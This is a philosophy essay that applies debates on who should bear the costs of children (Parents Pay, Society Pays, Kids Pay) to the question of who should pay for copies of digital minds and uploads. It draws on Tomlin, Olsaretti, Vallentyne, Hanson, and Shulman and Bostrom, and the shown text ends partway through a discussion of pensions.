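# Who should pay for copies of digital minds: the comparison with the costs of children

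## What is the dispute over the costs of children, and how does copying raise it?

Parental justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with what parents and non-parents owe each other over the costs and benefits of children. Children need food, shelter, schooling, medical care and years of supervision, and hardly anyone denies that they have a right to these things. Philosophers disagree about who should pay: the parents who chose to have children, everyone who gains from having a next generation, or the children themselves once they grow up.

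A similar dispute can arise over digital minds, which run on computer hardware and matter morally for their own sake. A digital mind might be an upload, which is a still hypothetical working computer model of a particular person's brain, or an artificial system with no human original. Software is easy to copy, and a copy of a digital mind would be a second mind that also needs hardware and electricity to go on living.

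In *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?* (2015), the political philosopher Patrick Tomlin sets out the human case with characters from *The Flintstones*. Fred and Wilma live next door to Barney and Betty. Neither couple has children, and each has its fair share of resources. Then Fred and Wilma have a daughter, Pebbles, which leaves them with less free time, less income and higher expenses.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes an uploaded contract lawyer who is considering making a copy of herself. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her favourite painting, and the copy would have to start without them. In Hanson's example an outsider offers to pay for the copy, but suppose instead that the lawyer makes it without outside funding. Pebbles and the copy each have a right to live. Can Fred and Wilma charge Barney and Betty for part of the cost of Pebbles,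 and can the lawyer charge her neighbours for part of the cost of the copy?

### Why a right to subsistence needs a payer

Billions of strangers respect Pebbles's right not to be harmed by leaving her alone, at no expense to themselves. Protecting her from harm does cost some money, for police and courts, but the duty itself mostly requires people to refrain from harming her, and everyone can owe it at once.

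Subsistence is different because a child needs someone to give her food, not just to leave her alone. Pebbles needs only one set of meals, so saying that everybody owes them to her does not help much. Without a rule for choosing a provider or dividing the cost, each neighbour can wait for another to feed her. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, describes creating children as creating costly entitlements, which either parents or society at large must meet.

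Olsaretti concludes in *Justice and the costs of children* that even if a theory of justice lists everything people can claim, we can't know who has to pay for any of it unless the theory also includes an account of who bears the costs of new people. She argues that most theories lack this account because theorists began with a society of fully formed adults and took the number of those adults as given.

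The lawyer's copy is in the same position as Pebbles. Even if everyone refrains from torturing it or tampering with its memories, it stops running unless someone pays for its electricity.

### The costs of care and the costs of added members

Olsaretti divides the costs of children in two. The costs of care are the time, energy and materials it takes to turn a needy infant into an independent adult. David Blazar and colleagues at the University of Maryland put them at $502,152 for the average American child from birth to age 18, according to the National Education Policy Center's newsletter *How Much Does It Really Cost to Raise a Child?* (2026). Their total covers housing, food, clothing, schooling and the time parents spend on things like homework and museum visits. If anything, the total is low, because for public schools the researchers counted only a child's main teachers, at about $6,000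 a year, which is less than half of what the schools spend per pupil.

The half-million dollars is the total of private and public spending. Existing societies already split this cost between parents and taxpayers, and the philosophers dispute whether they split it fairly.

The costs of added members arise once Pebbles grows up and has the same claims as any other adult. Depending on the theory of justice, she might be entitled to an equal share of natural resources, a basic minimum, or an equal share of what people produce by cooperating. Suppose that N people divide a fixed stock R equally. A newcomer cuts each share from R/N to R/(N+1), so every existing member loses R/(N(N+1)). Together they lose R/(N+1), which is the share the newcomer receives. Real stocks are not fixed, since newcomers also work, and a grown child may well add more than she takes. Tomlin warns against conflating the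 two kinds of cost. Someone could consistently charge parents for their daughter's upbringing and still think that everyone should share the cost of meeting her claims as an adult.

### What a copy costs

In Hanson's scenario, someone has to buy each copy a new brain and body, meaning a computer and a robotic or virtual body. The copy then needs energy, storage for its memories, and new hardware when the old wears out. There is almost no upbringing to pay for, because, as Hanson points out, copies do not need anyone to raise them to adulthood or train them for a profession. A lawyer's copy can draft contracts immediately. Most of what Blazar and colleagues counted therefore has no counterpart for copies.

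Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the hardware for a digital mind to eventually cost much less than the upkeep of a human brain and body. As an illustration, they imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. This ratio is not a measurement, but digital minds do seem likely to cost less to sustain than humans if hardware keeps getting cheaper.

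Yet parents can expect a child to support herself after about eighteen years, whereas the cost of powering a copy has no natural end date. A copy with a good job will pay this cost itself, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that good wages would last. If makers keep producing minds and hardware until a mind's wages only just equal the cost of adding another, wages could fall towards the bare cost of running a mind. Older minds that need more hardware for the same work could then earn less than they need to keep running. Without a subsidy, such a mind might last only a short time, even if it could otherwise live for centuries.

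Hanson expects that the upload population could grow as fast as factories made brains and bodies, provided that someone paid for them. Such growth would make the costs of added members serious. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment from taxes to everyone, in a world where copies have as strong a claim to it as humans do. Tax revenue could quickly run out, and an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tried to give every recipient an equal benefit per unit of money, most of the fund would go to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

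Neither Hanson nor Shulman and Bostrom sort a copy's expenses under Olsaretti's two headings, but doing so shows how copies differ from children. A child is expensive to raise and only gradually becomes a full claimant on common resources, whereas a copy costs next to nothing to raise and is a full claimant from its first minute. An argument about who should pay for upbringing may therefore barely apply to copies, while an argument about who should make room for new claimants applies as soon as a copy exists.

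### Three answers

Tomlin gave the two established positions their names and added a third.

**Parents Pay.** On this view, Fred and Wilma must bear the costs of looking after Pebbles out of their own fair share, because they chose to have her and so created the duties to look after her. Likewise, the maker of a copy, meaning whoever causes it to exist, must pay for it.

One view is that society should share the costs of raising children, because the next generation benefits everyone, including people who have no children. People who enjoy those benefits but leave the whole expense to parents are free-riding, so they owe a share. By the same reasoning, third parties would owe a share of the costs of a copied digital mind if they benefit from its existence.

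**Kids Pay.** Pebbles is the most obvious beneficiary of her own upbringing, and she may be liable for part of its cost once she is an adult. On this view, a copy would repay the cost of its own start in life. Hanson imagines copies that begin with a loan for their brain and body.

These views can be combined. Tomlin defends Kids Pay as one ground of liability among others, and thinks it would most likely work alongside Parents Pay. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, sorts the literature into "pro-sharing" and "anti-sharing" camps, but argues that this division is misleading because what matters is how much of the cost parents should bear.

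All three also answer a narrower question than they may seem to. Tomlin asks who owes the money *first*. If Fred and Wilma cannot pay, the state may still have to step in, and a defender of Parents Pay can agree. Tomlin and Elford also assume that everyone has a just share of resources before any child arrives. Real parents often do not, and mothers in particular carry burdens that justice may require others to relieve. So Parents Pay alone does not settle what policy on child benefit should be, and the same caution applies to copies. A mind that starts with no property, in a society that has never given digital minds a fair share of anything, is in a very different position from Fred and Wilma.

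### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between copying and having children goes back at least to Hanson's 1994 article. He writes that an upload thinking about a copy is "much like a parent considering making a child". She would weigh the price of the copy, the kind of life it could afford, and how much she would value having another being like herself around. He also compares uploads who would rather have many poorer copies than one richer copy to parents who accept the expense of children and give up a life of leisure.

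Hanson wants to predict how fast uploads would multiply. He treats who would want to pay for copies, and how much, as a question about demand, and his answer concerns wages and loans. He also discusses a tax on uploads and copies to compensate people who would otherwise lose out from the change, but he is not concerned with who has a *duty* to support a copy.

Little work since then has connected the two debates. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argued in 2015 that the creators of AI systems would probably have obligations to them similar to those of a parent to a child. Their claim concerns what a creator owes the new mind, and leaves open whether the creator may pass some of the expense on to others. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) compares creating an AI to having a child mainly to show where the comparison fails. In its example,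 a company called OpenMind creates an AI, Emma, for its own purposes and can foresee that the company will harm her in the process, whereas ordinary parents intend to love their child. The wrong it considers is the act of creation, and it does not discuss who should pay.

Shulman and Bostrom come closest to connecting this dispute with copying. They worry about public funds, and they ask what rules human societies would adopt if people could make a baby every few minutes in a reactor. But they are concerned with how humans and digital minds could share a world at all, and they do not discuss the dispute between parents and non-parents or the arguments from choice and benefit on which it depends.

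Philosophers of parental justice are still debating who should bear the costs of human children. Olsaretti names eleven who had written on the subject in recent decades and reports that most of them wanted parents to bear many or most of the costs. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, rejects the principle behind Tomlin's position. Hodgson (2025), in *Parental justice*, thinks the whole literature relies too heavily on the fact that parents make a voluntary choice. He would first ask how just institutions should define the rights and duties of a parent, and only then what a particular choice commits anyone to. His proposal has some appeal for copying, because institutions have not yet settled what a maker is responsible for.

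Olsaretti does not mention copying in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, but she pairs the question of who pays with one that copying also raises. She calls it the Numbers Question: how large may or should the population of a just society be? Human societies face this question over generations, but copying could force an answer within months. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, some participants suggested that copying may become the main way digital minds come into existence, whether users, companies or the minds themselves do the copying.

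Moving from "parents pay" to "the maker pays" therefore applies Tomlin's categories in a way that neither he nor Hanson does. This step needs its own defence, as do the corresponding steps for the other two views.

### What the comparison assumes about copies

The comparison with children assumes that a copy matters morally, has a claim to subsistence, and is a separate person from the original. If a copy had no moral status, its owner could stop paying and switch it off whenever the expense exceeded the benefit, and there would be no dispute over who should pay.

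Shulman and Bostrom question the second assumption, noting that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person who was copied.

Suppose that the lawyer and her copy are one person running in two places. The second computer is then one of her own living expenses, like a second home, and Parents Pay and Kids Pay don't apply because there is no new person. She must either pay for both machines or run on only one. Her savings belong to both instances, contrary to Hanson's stipulation that the original keeps everything. The two instances would have to split a single basic income if it went to each *person*, so N in the arithmetic of shares would not change. Third parties would pay little on this view, which gives them a motive to believe it.

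If a person's right to live is satisfied as long as she is running somewhere, nobody has to keep a second instance of her running. A firm that ran a million instances of one artificial mind could say that it faced only one claim to subsistence and had more than met it. Hanson thinks that some uploads would accept the end of an instance calmly, as no worse than forgetting a party, because the person loses only what has happened since the last copy was made.

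That attitude is easier to share on the first day than later. Hanson himself says the two minds are identical only at the moment of copying, and that their experiences then make them different. After twenty years of different work and different friends, it would be hard to describe the end of one as a lapse of memory in the other. The lawyer's own expense would by then have become another person's living costs, and it is difficult to see how anyone could name the day it changed. Treating the copy as a separate person from the start avoids having to name that day, though for the first few hours it may count one person as two.

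## Must whoever chooses to create a new person pay the whole cost?

Most defenders of Parents Pay rely on an argument about responsibility. Applied to Fred and Wilma, it runs like this:

1. People who start with a fair share of resources should bear the costs of their own choices.
2. Fred and Wilma chose to have Pebbles.
3. Pebbles has claims that somebody must meet. If Barney and Betty have to help meet them, they lose out because of a choice they did not make.
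4. So Fred and Wilma should meet the whole cost of Pebbles from their own share.

The argument seems to work just as well for the lawyer and her copy, and the premise about choice is even easier to accept. Some couples become parents by accident, and a couple who want one baby may get twins. But the lawyer specifies how many copies to start, and she has a good idea of what each will cost, because she runs on the same kind of hardware. A faulty script might start a thousand copies instead of ten, or a thief might copy her without her knowledge, but these would be exceptions.

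The philosophers who developed the argument were writing about children, and only Peter Vallentyne mentions anything like mass copying, in a remark about cloning.

### Luck egalitarianism and the desert island auction

The idea that people should bear the costs of their choices is central to luck egalitarianism, a group of theories that combine equality with personal responsibility. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Elford quotes, calls it unfair and unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Luck egalitarians usually add that an inequality can be fair if it results from people's choices. They distinguish option luck, the outcome of a risk that someone could have foreseen and declined, from brute luck, which people could not have avoided in this way. On this view, a gambler who loses a bet has bad option luck and must bear the loss, but someone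 who loses a leg to a lightning strike has bad brute luck, and society should compensate her.

Ronald Dworkin worked out a version called equality of resources. He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up a desert island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells as money. The auction succeeds if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. If many survivors want the only beach, whoever gets it must pay a lot and can afford little else. The price reflects what the others give up by not having it. People with expensive tastes can indulge them, but only with their own clamshells. One of Dworkin's characters, Louis, deliberately acquires an expensive taste and then asks for extra resources to satisfy it. Dworkin thinks it would be unfair to make the others pay.

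Suppose two of the survivors have a baby after the auction. Casal and Williams (2004), in *Equality of resources and procreative justice*, would let people decide how many children to have, but they see some injustice if other people's resources then go to those children. They think that, ideally, whatever the child receives should come from the parents' share alone, a view they call Parental Provision. Elford notes that they accept the case is different if the child benefits the others.

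Eric Rakowski makes the same point more bluntly, writing that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". He holds particular people responsible for each child, whether they planned it or were careless, and asks what right two people have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share.

Hillel Steiner and Vallentyne argue from a numerical example, which Olsaretti quotes. Two people divide 60 units equally. One of them deliberately uses up 20 of his 30 units and then proposes an equal split of the remaining 40, which would give him 20 and take 10 from his companion. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that he had a right to an equal *initial* share, which nobody has to keep topping up. They find it just as implausible that, if he instead created another adult, he could propose splitting the 60 units three ways and keep 20 for himself.

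Olsaretti follows the example for another generation, on the assumption that the total stays at 60 and each person has only one parent:

| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any births | 30 | 30 | | |
| Everyone shares, one child | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Everyone shares, one grandchild | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Parents provide, one child | 30 | 0 | 30 | |
| Parents provide, one grandchild | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

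If parents provide for their children, the non-parent keeps 30 units throughout, and each parent in turn must give up everything. These terms are harsh because the total never grows. Bruce Ackerman, another defender of the view, imagines a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of manna. He says they may have two million children as long as they invest enough to have at least two million grains when the children come of age.

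Steiner and Vallentyne presumably made their new person an adult to keep the example simple, but the lawyer's copy really would be an additional adult. If she owns W units, needs m for herself and must give each copy a share s, she can make at most (W − m)/s copies. She could invest first, like Ackerman's colonists, and make more copies later. But the colonists' investments can grow throughout their children's childhood, whereas the lawyer must have each copy's share ready when she starts the copy.

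### Vallentyne's two duties

On his own, Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, sets out what people owe when they create someone. He recognises two special duties:

- **To the offspring:** procreators must ensure that the offspring's life prospects are "non-negative", which means that its life is worth living.
- **To everyone else:** procreators must ensure that the offspring does not disadvantage others, either by violating their rights or by adversely affecting their equality rights and duties.

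He uses "equality rights and duties" to mean people's claims to help in reaching equal life prospects, and their duties to give such help. A life has zero value if it is exactly as good for the person as not existing. He judges the offspring's prospects at the moment when the offspring first matters morally. Each duty has three parts. People must not procreate if the risk of a bad result is unacceptable. If they do procreate, they must do their part to keep the risk acceptable, for example by looking after the child if they were counting on doing so. And if the bad result happens, they owe compensation.

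Vallentyne accepts what seems a very low standard, a life barely worth living, because he sees problems with anything higher. If parents owed their child at least average prospects, they would wrong the child by creating her with a good but below-average life, even though this life is better for her than none. If they owed her the best life they could provide, rich children would have more valuable rights against their parents than poor children, which an egalitarian should find suspect. So he leaves everything above the minimum to a general duty to promote equality, which all adults share.

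So Pebbles has a claim against everybody to equal prospects. If she starts out below average, Barney and Betty may have to give more than before. If there is a limit on what each person must give, helping Pebbles may instead leave someone else without the help they needed. Either way, Fred and Wilma must compensate whoever loses. If her prospects are average or better from the start, her parents owe no such compensation. In principle, then, Vallentyne makes parents pay for the disadvantage their child brings to others, which need not equal the whole cost of the child.

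Vallentyne imagines people who create huge numbers of offspring, "e.g., millions through cloning", with lives barely worth living. Equality would require everyone else to transfer resources to the newcomers until all were poor. He finds it grossly implausible that anyone is free to do this, and concludes that procreators must cover the equality costs of their offspring. Someone with enough hardware could make a million copies of a digital mind without the million pregnancies that cloning humans would require.

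The example shows that something must prevent people from creating claimants without limit. A cap on numbers would do that, as would a charge that began with the tenth copy, so it doesn't follow that the maker of a single copy, or the parents of a single child, must cover every cost to others.

Vallentyne thinks the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including animals that people breed or create in a laboratory, so his theory should cover digital minds too. Under this theory, the maker of a copy owes very little to the copy itself. If the maker buys it one afternoon of electricity and it enjoys the afternoon, its life is short but worth living, and the maker has met the duty to the offspring. The maker owes much more to others, because a copy with one afternoon to live has prospects far below average and so has a strong claim on everyone for more running time.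 The maker must compensate everyone who has to provide that time.

The clause about rights violations also matters more in practice for copies. Vallentyne holds parents partly liable for wrongs their children commit, even as adults, in proportion to how much the parents contributed to the risk. He calls the case of a child who is virtually certain to violate people's rights highly hypothetical. But anyone who copies a mind with a long record of fraud has good evidence that the copy is likely to commit fraud too.

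### Which costs come with a choice?

The principle that people should bear the costs of their choices does not specify which costs. Elford quotes an example of Olsaretti's about a reckless motorcyclist who crashes and is badly hurt. Should passers-by leave her at the roadside, even if she might die? Should she go to hospital and pay for the treatment, and at what price? May passers-by take her motorcycle? May her employer dismiss her if she now limps? Believing in responsibility does not answer these questions. Olsaretti says we also need a *principle of stakes*, which specifies what people may justly gain or lose by a given choice.

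For Fred and Wilma, the whole cost might mean eighteen years of meals and schooling, or it might also include everything that Pebbles can claim as an adult. The range is far wider for a copy, which might run for centuries. Does the lawyer's command to create a copy commit her to paying for all of them, even after the copy has had every chance to earn its own living? The fact that she chose deliberately doesn't settle this, because it is equally true whether the rule charges her for one year or a thousand.

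Defenders of Parents Pay can reply that costs to *other people* are a special case. If the motorcyclist hits a parked car, its owner is worse off through no choice of his own, which luck egalitarians call unfair. Barney and Betty seem to be in the same position as the car's owner.

Elford answers with two neighbours, Melody and Matilda. Melody likes jazz, Matilda likes country music, and each can hear what the other plays. Each prefers playing alone to both playing, both playing to silence, and silence to hearing only the other's music. If only Melody plays, she makes Matilda worse off, but Matilda could have been as well off as Melody by playing too, so Elford thinks Matilda can't complain of unfairness. Similarly, if Barney and Betty had the same opportunity to have children and share the cost, it isn't unfair to them that they share the cost of Pebbles. There may be other reasons to charge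 parents, but they need a separate argument.

This reply depends on equal opportunity, and Elford admits that opportunities are far from equal in the real world. With copying, the inequality could be enormous. A human who hasn't been uploaded can't copy herself, while a firm with a large data centre might start a million copies in a day. If everyone had to share the cost of copies, Barney and Betty could not offset their share by making copies of their own. So the complaint that fails against parents in a fair society could succeed against makers of copies, at least until most people can make them on similar terms.

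In *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti (2017) rejects several possible justifications for Parental Provision and argues that having and rearing children differs from other choices for which we hold people responsible. In her handbook chapter on population size, she considers a society that follows this view consistently. Pebbles would have a claim to her fair share only against her parents, Fred and Wilma. If they couldn't pay, Barney and Betty would have to help, but this would be an injustice to Barney and Betty, which society would accept only to avoid a worse injustice to Pebbles.

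The same would apply to future generations. Olsaretti imagines a child who comes into existence as a fully formed adult just after the previous generation has died. Under Parental Provision, ideally only the child's parents would have had to save anything for it, and their childless contemporaries could have used up their own shares. Some environmentalists like Parental Provision because it counts against large families, but they would also have to accept wasteful consumption by people with no children. Olsaretti thinks Parental Provision abandons a core egalitarian commitment, which John Rawls expressed by saying that citizens share one another's fate.

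Her objection seems just as strong for copies. If the lawyer's copy could claim a fair share only from the lawyer, other people would not be treating it as a fellow citizen. Vallentyne's theory partly avoids this problem, because it gives the copy a claim against everyone and then lets them recover their losses from the maker. Olsaretti could reply that if the others always get their money back, they aren't really sharing the copy's fate.

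She also argues that non-parents' fair shares consist mostly of the products of cooperation, which continues only because people have and raise children. When Barney complains that Pebbles reduces his share, he is comparing it with a share that other people's children have already made larger. If he wants to be unaffected by other people's children, he must also give up the benefits they bring. His share would then be so small that hardly any child could reduce it further, and Parental Provision would do little to limit population growth.

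Olsaretti's reply does not apply to the first copies. Before anyone copies a digital mind, nothing Barney owns has come from copies, so he can object to losing what he already has. His complaint would weaken over time. After fifty years of copies designing power stations and drafting contracts, they would have produced much of his share, and Olsaretti's reply would apply to him again.

### Is having a child like having an expensive taste?

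Casal and Williams compare parents who want others to share their costs with Louis and his expensive taste. Egalitarians in Dworkin's tradition don't want the state to rank ways of life, so they can't object, as many people would, that raising a child is more important than a taste for fine food. Olsaretti (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes parental justice as a test case for theories that don't rely on a comprehensive view of what makes a life good. If the state can't declare parenthood better than surfing, it needs some other reason to subsidise parents and not surfers.

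There are several possible reasons for others to share the cost of raising children. Hodgson points out that society depends on people becoming parents and that many people reasonably make parenthood an important part of their life plan. These people can object if society unfairly puts parenthood out of their reach, and their objection doesn't require parenthood to be good for everyone.

Elford imagines that Jennifer has an overwhelming desire to be a parent, which she did not choose, while Kayla has no such desire and prefers much cheaper things. If equality includes how well people can satisfy their preferences, a subsidy for parents could make the two women's opportunities more equal. Anne Alstott, who writes on law and the family, argues that a fair society owes parents something special in return because it expects them to give their children continuous, intimate care for eighteen years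 or longer and tells them "Do Not Exit". A luck egalitarian could answer that Fred and Wilma knew about this demand before they had Pebbles, and that when someone knowingly signs a contract for monthly payments, nobody else has to help her just because she can't get out of it.

None of these arguments applies well to a firm that makes ten thousand copies of the lawyer to sell legal work. The firm has no life plan and no unchosen longing for children. It can compare the full cost of the copies with the revenue it expects, and not make them if they aren't worth it. The copies also don't need anyone to give up eighteen years to look after them. The case for charging those who make copies for profit is therefore stronger than the case for charging parents.

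An upload who wants a descendant is more like Jennifer. The upload can't become pregnant, and making a copy may be the closest she can come to having a child. If a human's wish for a family justifies a subsidy, hers might too, at least for the first copy or two, though hardly for the thousandth. A government would also have trouble checking motives, since a firm could pay uploads to say they wanted descendants.

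### What if the parents are unjustly poor?

If Fred and Wilma are poor because of injustice, making them pay the whole cost of a child adds to their disadvantage and may mean they can't afford to have one.

Vallentyne sees nothing wrong with Fred and Wilma finding children hard to afford if they began with at least average prospects and became poor through bad choices or unlucky gambles. If they began with below-average prospects, he thinks society already owes them help, and the amount should take into account what children would cost them. In principle, this help leaves them with no net disadvantage.

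In practice the help may never arrive, even though the child will certainly cost money. Luck egalitarians could respond by dividing the cost. Fred and Wilma would still pay for the basic care that any child needs, but not for bringing Pebbles's prospects up to those of better-off children. It seems wrong to charge them for that part when the same inequality has held them back. Richer parents could pay for it, since they too chose to have children, and Barney and Betty would still pay nothing. Hodgson similarly suggests that in a society that wants fewer births, rich parents should pay the full cost of their children or even more, and poorer parents only a share.

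An upload who has never had a fair share of anything can appeal to poverty, though a wealthy firm that makes copies can't. Splitting the cost would help her less than it helps Fred and Wilma, because she would still have to pay for basic subsistence, which makes up most of the cost of a copy. A more generous rule would be easy to abuse, because a firm could get one penniless copy to make a million others and leave the public to pay, unless the law treated the firm as their maker.

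### What if just institutions come first?

Hodgson thinks the responsibility argument starts from a mistake, because it confuses two kinds of responsibility. What he calls *agential* responsibility concerns whether an action or failure reflects on you, while *substantive* responsibility concerns what you have to provide or pay for. If you fall into a temporary coma and your neighbour pays for a taxi to take your child to school, nobody can blame you for failing to drive her, but you should still pay the fare. You have substantive responsibility without agential responsibility. The reverse is also possible. If you deliberately go for a walk on a windy day and a branch falls on you, you don't lose your claim to help.

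Even if Fred and Wilma fully intended to have Pebbles, it doesn't follow that they must pay the whole cost. According to Hodgson, that also depends on how easily others could have given them better options and how much sharing the cost would burden those others. These are questions of justice, so we can't assume the answers when we build a theory of justice.

Hodgson follows Rawls and begins with institutions. Family law, schools, health care and employment law together define the social position of parent, and what people take on by becoming parents depends on how a just society would define that position. A just society needs enough children to keep its institutions going, but not so many that its schools and hospitals can't cope. Between these limits, citizens may vote for a higher or lower birth rate and adjust the cost of having children to achieve it. If they may do this, he argues,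 it would be odd to insist that the parents' choice to have children should by itself determine how much they pay.

Hodgson does not say how large the parents' share should be, and he admits he has not shown how to combine all the relevant considerations. So under his proposal, a just society might still make parents, or makers of digital minds, pay nearly everything.

Part of Hodgson's case rests on facts about human beings. People grow old and stop working long before they die, so every society needs a next generation. Even if robots did most of the work, he thinks, we would still need other humans for emotional support and to serve as judges and political representatives. The robots he has in mind are machines for doing jobs, and he does not consider whether an uploaded person could serve as a judge. A society of digital minds that did not age would also not need replacements in the same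 way.

He does mention that a society can also gain members by admitting adult immigrants, whom it did not have to raise. He considers this "necessarily exceptional and parasitic", presumably because some other society has to raise them first. Copies would also arrive as adults, but copying the lawyer would not take a lawyer away from anyone. Copying could perhaps help an ageing society renew itself, which would give makers a reason to ask for public support that they would not have in a society that already had enough people.

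Too many copies may be the more likely problem. Hodgson objects to leaving the birth rate entirely to individuals, partly because someone with seven or eight children has much more influence over it than someone with none. A firm that made a million copies would have more influence than all the parents in a city. A just society would probably charge makers for their copies, and if they still made too many, it could charge them more than the copies cost. Under Hodgson's approach, makers could then owe at least as much as under Rakowski's, though for a different reason.

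No society has yet defined the position of *maker*. If the significance of a choice depends on the institutions around it, a firm might argue that making copies currently commits it to nothing. Accepting this argument would reward firms for making copies before lawmakers acted. The firm would also be misunderstanding the proposal, because Hodgson asks how just institutions *would* define a position, and people can try to answer that before the institutions exist.

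But they may take years to agree, and the copies will need electricity in the meantime. Hodgson's own considerations suggest that the maker should pay for now, since the firm could usually have waited without losing much and the public had no chance to set terms. If a legislature later decides that copies serve a public purpose, it can refund part of what makers have paid. If the public pays first, it would be much harder to recover the money from a firm that has since closed.

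## Must others share the cost because new people benefit them?

According to the responsibility argument, Fred and Wilma may not pass the cost of raising Pebbles on to their neighbours. But Pebbles will grow up and get a job, and her taxes will help pay for Barney and Betty's pensions and hospital care. If they gain from her upbringing, perhaps they should help pay for it. Tomlin calls this view Society Pays.

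In *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, Bou-Habib and Olsaretti quote the economist Nancy Folbre's well-known statement of the idea. She points out that employers profit from productive workers, that the elderly live partly on taxes paid by the young, and that everyone gains from having law-abiding neighbours. The philosopher Rolf George made a similar argument in 1987, which Sabine Hohl discusses in *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* (2020). George compared children to capital investments. Someone who invests in a factory can keep the profits, but parents can't keep what their grown children produce, because those children are free agents and their work benefits everybody. George thought it unjust for parents to pay the whole cost of raising children and then get no more from public funds than non-parents do.

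The argument goes like this:

1. By raising Pebbles, Fred and Wilma produce benefits that reach Barney and Betty.
2. People who receive important benefits from the costly efforts of others should pay a share of the cost.
3. So Barney and Betty should pay a share of the cost of Pebbles.

If Barney and Betty benefit from new people but refuse to share the cost, they are free-riding. Philosophers call this the public goods argument because the benefits, like clean air, reach them whether or not they contribute.

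Bou-Habib and Olsaretti think this directly answers the responsibility argument. If having children leaves other people better off, there is no loss for the parents to cover. The benefit to others also gives the state a reason to subsidise parents but not surfers, since nearly everyone wants there to be enough taxpayers, whatever they think of family life.

### The fair play principle

The second premise is a version of the fair play principle. Under this principle, if some people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed it in 1955 to explain why people should obey the law, and Rawls later adopted it. In the debate about children, philosophers apply it to sharing costs as well as following rules.

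Robert Nozick rejected the principle because it seems to let people impose obligations on you by doing you favours you never asked for. He imagines neighbours who take turns running a local radio programme. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it if you would rather have no programme than give up a day to run it.

Defenders of fair play usually respond by adding conditions:

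- **Worth the cost.** The good must be worth more to the recipient than the contribution he has to make. The radio programme fails this test.
- **Burdensome to produce.** If nobody gave anything up to provide the good, there is no burden to share.
- **Accepted or unavoidable.** A. John Simmons suggests that people may have to accept a benefit actively before they owe anything for it. But nobody can decline national defence, so others, such as George Klosko, look for goods so important that we can presume everyone wants them.
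- **Part of a cooperative scheme.** The producers and recipients must be working together in some sense.

Some philosophers also require the producers to intend to benefit other people.

Elford illustrates the standard argument with a fire service. Some people fund it or work in it, everyone gets the protection, and the protection is worth more than each person's share of the cost. Elford points out that even if the firefighters have happier lives than the residents, it would be unfair to leave them with the whole burden of a service that protects everybody.

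Raising children seems to meet the first three conditions. It is a huge burden, and Barney can't easily avoid living among other people's grown children. He would probably be much worse off in a society with no young people, although some environmentalists doubt that one more person in a rich country is a benefit on balance. It is less clear that Barney and Betty are in any joint enterprise with Fred and Wilma.

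### What if parents would have children anyway?

Fred and Wilma had Pebbles because they wanted a daughter. They weren't thinking about Barney's pension, and they would have had her even if he had lived on another continent. Similarly, if you plant roses because you like them, passers-by who enjoy them don't owe you part of the cost.

Casal and Williams object that fairness requires non-parents to contribute only if parents take on the costs in order to benefit others, which most parents don't. They also doubt that parents and non-parents are engaged in a cooperative venture. *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995) concludes that justice between the two groups is asymmetric. It need not require subsidising parents if they produce a public good, but it may require taxing them if they threaten to produce a public bad. The asymmetry makes some sense, because it is easier to justify objecting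 to a loss you didn't choose than charging people for a benefit they didn't ask for. Under this view, people who make copies could owe money if the copies did harm but receive nothing if the copies did good.

Olsaretti thinks Casal and Williams make the intention condition too strict. She has a point, since a firefighter who joined for the excitement still protects the town and should still be paid. But the town set up the fire service to put out fires, and nobody started Fred and Wilma's family to fund pensions. Her main answer, in a 2013 article, was to look for such a purpose outside the family.

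### Children as socialised goods

Olsaretti noticed that some of the most important benefits of children are not public goods. As Hodgson explains, a government can't defend a country without also defending the non-parents who live there, but it could exclude them from a pension scheme. Pensions also differ from clean air because money paid to one person is no longer available to another.

Suppose Fred, Wilma, Barney and Betty have retired, and Pebbles pays 40 units in tax to support them. If everyone gets the same pension, each receives 10. If only parents get pensions, Fred and Wilma receive 20 each, and Barney and Betty get nothing. Olsaretti calls the first a unified welfare system and the second a split one. A government that chooses the unified system gives Barney and Betty 20 units that it could have given Fred and Wilma.

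For this reason she calls children *socialised goods*, meaning goods whose benefits institutions deliberately spread to everyone. Barney benefits in the public goods argument because nobody can stop the benefits from reaching him, whereas in the socialised goods argument he benefits because the government takes part of what Pebbles earns and gives it to him. What Fred and Wilma were thinking when they had Pebbles therefore no longer matters, because the legislature intends the money to reach everybody. There is also clearly a common scheme, because the law makes everyone take part. In her handbook chapter, Olsaretti likewise suggests that if a universal pension system socialises the benefits of children, justice to parents may require socialising the costs too.

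Hohl objects that Pebbles will also grow old and draw a pension, whereas Barney and Betty haven't added anyone who will need one. If every generation is the same size, taxes, pensions, productivity and lifespans stay constant, and nobody enters or leaves the country, Pebbles will take out as much as she pays in over her lifetime. Her parents therefore haven't given the system a surplus to pass on to the neighbours. Hohl doubts that an ageing society is any different. An extra worker helps to support a large retired generation, but she later joins a retired generation that is larger than the one after it.

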